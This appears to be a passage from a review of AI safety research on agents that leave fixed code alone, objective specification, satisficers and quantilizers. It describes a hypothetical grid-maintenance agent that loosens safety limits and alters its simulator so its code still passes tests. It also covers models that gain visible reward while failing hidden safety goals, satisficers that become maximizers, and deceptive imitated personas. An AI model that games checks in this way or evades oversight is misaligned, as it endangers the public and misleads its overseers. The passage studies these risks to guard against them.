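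A learned habit of editing does not fully explain these results, because models also left many flawed fixes alone. Models also differ widely. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) reports a small test that deleted facts the agents needed. Claude Opus said in all eight of its runs that it could not proceed, while GPT-5 said so in none of its eight. Training may account for that difference, but the two models also used different harnesses.

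A direct test would train several copies of one model on the same kinds of coding tasks, penalize unneeded edits, and vary only the share of tasks in which the bug is already fixed. If Gloaguen and colleagues are right, copies that saw more fixed tasks should correctly abstain more often. Each fixed task should have a partly fixed counterpart, in training and in the final evaluation, so that a copy can't succeed just by abstaining more. Also testing the copies on documentation would show whether they had learned to check in general if an edit is needed or only to recognize fixed code.

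### Unattended maintenance

Agents that maintain software without supervision make fewer unreviewed changes when they are better at abstaining, and so cause fewer regressions (faults in features that used to work). Suppose an agent handles 1,000 bug reports a month, and 200 of them describe bugs that are already fixed. At GPT-5.4 mini's rates in FixedBench, it would make 79 unneeded changes if given only the reports, and 23 if also given the option to abstain. FixedBench doesn't measure how many such changes would break something. Agents may also mistake a real bug for a fixed one, so a developer can require a second check before closing any report that an agent calls already fixed.

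These benchmarks are weak evidence of how systems with more power would behave. They use isolated copies of software, where a bad change harms nobody and researchers know the right answer. An agent that manages a power grid or trains other AI systems might take irreversible steps in situations with no known right answer. An agent that leaves fixed code alone might still resist being shut down or use access it doesn't need. Doing nothing can also be dangerous, as when an agent wrongly concludes that someone has already fixed a security hole.

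## The case for systems that stop at good enough

A stopping rule applied from outside can't help if a system keeps trying to raise its score once people are using it. Some researchers have therefore proposed building limits into the system's goal, either by setting a score that counts as enough or by keeping its choices close to what people would choose. A recent mathematical argument suggests that very capable systems may need such limits.

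### How much a safe objective has to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models a designer who wants an agent to bring about good outcomes. An outcome is everything the agent will observe in future, and the true reward gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer can't write this reward down exactly, so they give the agent a fixed proxy. The agent learns how its environment works, then chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The proxy is "consequentialist", meaning it scores only the outcome and not the actions that led to it.

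Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if the average true reward is below a threshold somewhere between the results of two imaginary robots. One is untrained and knows nothing about its surroundings, so it will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The other is superintelligent and maximizes an arbitrary reward, so it may rearrange the world to suit a meaningless target, which is much worse. Depending on where the threshold is, "catastrophic" can therefore include results only slightly worse than the useless robot's.

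Their practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy measures the number of outages and whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator to keep the code passing. This reduces the outage count but makes a major blackout more likely.

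The main theorem gives the least information about the true reward that a proxy must contain for the agent to reach the threshold V:

bits ≥ (1/p) × [V log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v))].

Here v is roughly the average true reward from maximizing an arbitrary objective. For each outcome, we can average the chance that a capable agent is able to bring it about over the possible environments, and p is the highest of these averages.

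A simplified case shows why the bound holds. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, with a reward of 1, and the rest have a reward of 0. Suppose also that the outcomes are divided at random into a billion groups. The agent will be able to reach only one group, and the designer has to write the proxy without knowing which. The agent then brings about the outcome the proxy ranks highest in that group. To reach a threshold of 0.5, the proxy must rank a safe outcome first in about half the groups, whereas an arbitrary ranking would do so in only 0.1% of them. This takes about 4 bits per group, or 4 billion bits.

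A person who compares two answers supplies at most one bit, so this would require at least 4 billion comparisons. But 4 billion bits is only half a gigabyte, far less than the text used to train a large language model, which also contains a great deal about what people want. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. However, the theorem counts the bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, not to describe it in full. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, about ten bits are enough, however long the description. Their larger estimate therefore holds only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. That may be true among all the ways a superintelligent agent could rearrange the world, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

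### The assumptions behind the theorem

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one blackout is bad doesn't help predict whether a nearly identical one is bad. In practice, reward models depend on generalizing between similar outcomes. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes fall into known groups, with the same reward for every outcome in a group. The bound then depends on the chance of reaching a group instead of a single outcome. They argue that this may change little, because similar outcomes tend to be reachable in the same environments.

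That argument is less convincing for broad groups. "The grid runs as usual" covers a vast number of outcomes, and a capable agent could nearly always bring about one of them. If the most reachable group has a 50% chance of being reachable, the bound in the simplified case falls from 4 billion bits to 8. But the designer would still have to define "as usual" for the agent, and the theorem assumes the agent already has definitions of the groups.

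The agent also has to know its environment and maximize the proxy fully. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually stop training early and then freeze the model, and that the frozen model does not explicitly maximize anything in use. It is an open question whether such a model can still behave like a maximizer. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives some reason for concern. It tested language models in simple simulated environments called gridworlds, where leading models earned high visible rewards while doing worse on hidden safety objectives. The models had not been trained on those tasks, so stopping task training early would not have prevented this.

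Finally, the proxy never changes. An agent that asks people about uncertain outcomes as it works doesn't need all the information in advance. Marklund and colleagues see this as a possible way to reduce risk without limiting capability, but they leave open when it would work.

### Goldilocks' law

Their companion result, "Goldilocks' Law", concerns an agent that stays close to the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment. The agent maximizes

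λ × expected proxy reward − KL divergence from those policies,

where a larger λ means stronger optimization. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little information the designer can supply, some proxy and some positive λ will do better than the uninformed policies. The only condition is that these policies sometimes differ in true value.

The proof uses a proxy equal to the scaled-down true reward plus random noise. As λ rises from zero, the average true value initially grows at a rate equal to the scaling factor times the variance in true value among the starting policies. If there are two equally likely starting policies, worth 1 and 0, and the scaling factor is 0.1, then the variance is 0.25 and the rate is 0.025. Setting λ to 0.1 therefore raises the average true value from 0.5 to only about 0.5025.

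The theorem therefore guarantees an improvement only for a suitable proxy, and that improvement may be tiny. It gives a developer no way to find the right λ. Karwowski and colleagues' rule gives a stopping point, but only when someone can say how wrong the proxy might be.

### Satisficing

A satisficer accepts any option that reaches a set threshold. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes an agent whose threshold is an expected total of nine paperclips. Once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, it has met that threshold and has no need to turn the rest of the world into paperclips.

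The threshold doesn't determine which qualifying option the agent chooses. Suppose an agent has to raise a shop's sales by 5%. Clearer product descriptions might achieve this, but so might false advertising or an attack on a competitor's website. If all three reach the threshold, the choice depends on details such as the order in which the agent considers them.

An extreme gamble can also qualify as good enough. A commenter on Armstrong's post points out that a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips gives an expected total of ten. The commenter suggests capping the value of each outcome at nine before taking the average, which makes this gamble almost worthless. But the agent then maximizes the capped score, which it can always raise slightly by becoming more certain that it has nine paperclips. Armstrong warns that such an agent might count its paperclips obsessively.

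Armstrong's main objection is that a satisficer may turn itself into a maximizer. A maximizer always achieves at least as high an expected score as a satisficer with the same goal, so for an agent that can edit its own code, becoming one may be the easiest way to reach the threshold. Another commenter gives an example in which it is the only way. Sally, who needs an expected nine paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, she can take nine or refuse them and get ten. A satisficer would accept the nine, so Sally's expected total is 8.5 unless she becomes a maximizer, which would refuse them and raise the total to exactly nine.

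Other commenters reply that Sally could plan in advance to refuse the nine without changing herself. A satisficer that can already reach its threshold also has no reason to become a maximizer, although nothing in its goal rules it out. The danger is therefore greatest when the target is hard to reach. Even a satisficer that never changes its own code might build a separate maximizer to do the work, and that second system could continue after the first was satisfied.

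*Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* develops a related idea, in which the agent tries to make the expected value of some quantity equal a target. Overshooting counts as a miss, so the agent has less reason to create a maximizer. But the expected value can match the target even when the possible outcomes are extreme. For example, an equal chance of 18 and zero exactly meets a target of nine.

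### Quantilizers

In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more precise form of restraint, the quantilizer. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the probability that a trusted person would take each one. It ranks the actions by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. To approximate this with q = 0.01, a developer could draw 1,000 answers from a language model trained to imitate people and pick one at random from the ten with the highest proxy scores.

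Restricting the choice to the top 1% makes each remaining action at most 100 times as likely as before. In general, if D(a) is the base probability of action a, the quantilizer chooses it with probability at most D(a)/q. If h(a) is the action's hidden harm, which can't be negative, then

expected harm ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) × h(a) = (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution.

To limit the risk of a harmful action, the developer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful. *Embedded Agency* compares choosing an action at random to picking from a heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. If the heap has 10,000 apples, a random pick from the best-looking 100 will be rotten at most 1% of the time.

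A quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes no action more than 100 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Expected harm is therefore at most 100 times the base level, and the KL divergence is at most log 100, or 4.6 nats. A KL budget of 4.6 nats gives weaker protection. It would allow an action with a base probability of one in a million to be chosen 38% of the time, whereas the quantilizer would choose it at most once in 10,000 times.

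This difference matters when a proxy makes rare but enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can earn arbitrarily high proxy reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the starting model. The reward models they examined seemed to have light-tailed errors, for which a KL penalty works much better, but they warn that future sources of reward could have heavy-tailed ones.

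Best-of-n sampling also limits harm, because it can't return an answer the model never sampled. The expected harm from the best of 100 answers is at most 100 times the expected harm of a single answer. A quantilizer with the same limit gets higher proxy scores, choosing an answer at the 99.5th percentile on average, compared with about the 99th for best-of-100. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor proved that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way.

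MIRI adds that a quantilizer avoids one of the main problems with satisficers, which is that they might hand control to a maximizer. Doing so might raise the proxy score a great deal, but if a person would do it only once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do it at most once in 10,000.

### Choosing q

A smaller q raises the proxy score but weakens the limit on harm. Suppose the base distribution's proxy scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and the trusted person's actions cause an average hidden loss of 0.1 points. The guaranteed true score is the average proxy score minus 0.1/q, the largest possible expected loss.

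| q | KL limit (nats) | Average proxy score | Largest expected hidden loss | Guaranteed true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 17.5 | 1.0 | 16.5 |
| 0.03 | 3.5 | 22.7 | 3.3 | 19.3 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 26.7 | 10.0 | 16.7 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 33.7 | 100.0 | −66.3 |

The guarantee peaks near q = 0.03 and then collapses, much like the gold reward in overoptimization. It describes the worst case, so actual results may be better. Finding the peak requires an estimate of the hidden loss. If the true hidden loss from the person's actions averages 1 point, the guarantee at q = 0.03 falls to −10.7.

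The guarantee also requires that actions can't have large hidden benefits. For example, a technician's dull maintenance work might score poorly on the proxy but prevent accidents, while some of the highest-scoring shortcuts cause them. The hidden effects might cancel out on average, but a quantilizer would drop the maintenance and keep the shortcuts. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has any guarantee. If harms are limited but benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimization. Carey's post from the same year, *When to use quantilization*, suggests that fully general, autonomous tasks may have unlimited hidden effects in both directions, which would leave quantilizers without a guarantee on the tasks with the highest stakes.

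Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using human demonstrations as the base distribution. The tasks were driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop forward, and playing pinball without trapping the ball in a spot where it scores forever. On all three, the quantilizers beat a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. The poor pinball result may be due to a shortage of data, since the top 1% of 380 pinball games is only about four games, while the top 1% of the 3,835 hopping demonstrations is about 38.

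### Where the base distribution comes from

Nobody can write down the probability of everything a trusted person might do. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests using a language model trained on human text as the base distribution, and prompting it to act as a good and capable person. The model might still imitate someone who only claims to be good. A smaller q also favors more unusual characters, which might include a deceptive AI posing as a helpful expert. One commenter replies that a quantilizer only has to be safer than systems that don't imitate people, but agrees that an unsafe base distribution is the more important problem.

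Even a faithful imitation can be wrong about rare actions. Suppose a person would never delete a company's backups. Watching 10,000 decisions isn't enough to rule deletion out, so an imitator might give it a probability of one in 10,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could then delete the backups 1% of the time. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proves a similar weakness in KL penalties based on a learned imitator. It proposes a pessimistic imitator that gives low probability to anything the person might never do and requests help when it is too uncertain. With suitable settings, a penalty based on this imitator restrains the agent at least as much as one based on the trusted person's true behavior would. However, people may have to keep answering the imitator's requests.

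### Repeated decisions

MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster requires three steps, and a person has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of taking each one. The person's chance of causing the disaster is one in a billion. A system that quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.01 could take each step 10% of the time, which raises the chance of disaster to as much as one in a thousand, a millionfold increase.

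Quantilizing over complete plans keeps the increase to a factor of 100, but the developer needs a base distribution over whole plans and a way to score them before the agent acts. To get the same limit over ten separate decisions, q would have to be about 0.63 for each, so the system could discard only the worst 37% of options at each step. A long project therefore gets either a weak guarantee or very little optimization.

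### The price of restraint

A quantilizer is unlikely to find a cancer treatment that no person would think of, since such a plan has almost no probability under the base distribution. It also needs a lot of computation. Finding an action in the top 1% takes about 100 samples, and finding one in the top 0.01% takes about 10,000. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that developers would probably gain more by training larger models for longer. Developers could reduce the sampling needed by training a second model on the selected answers, but that model would no longer have the same guarantee.

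Competition makes these drawbacks harder to accept. If one company limits its system and another doesn't, customers can see the difference in performance but not the accidents that the limit prevents. Companies accept some restraint when it improves the product, which is one reason they use KL penalties and early stopping. They have less reason to accept it when the harm is rare or mostly affects other people, and those are the cases where a limit like Taylor's would matter most.

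Many researchers would therefore rather improve the objective or its supervision. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) keeps best-of-n sampling but subtracts a penalty from the reward of answers that look unusual compared with the model's ordinary output. Suppose one answer has a reward of 5 and a penalty of 3, and another has a reward of 4 and a penalty of 0.5. The program picks the second, because its corrected reward is 3.5 and the first answer's is 2. The correction works only if the penalty is large for answers that exploit the reward model, so an exploit that looks ordinary could still be picked.

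*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, discusses a different remedy, myopic optimization. The agent earns reward for steps that an overseer approves in advance, not for their later results, so it gains nothing from a long scheme that the overseer doesn't understand. The method gives up some performance, because the agent can't learn strategies whose value the overseer doesn't see.

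Evidence from language models partly supports improving the objective instead of limiting optimization. In Baldo and colleagues' experiments, correcting the reward worked better than stopping at the perfect moment. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that developers need both, because weaker optimization doesn't repair an unreliable reward and a corrected reward can still fail under very strong optimization. Limiting optimization is most useful against errors that nobody has found yet, since developers can't correct those, but this also makes its value hard to demonstrate. Google DeepMind makes this point about myopic optimization, which helps most when the overseer wouldn't notice that anything was wrong.
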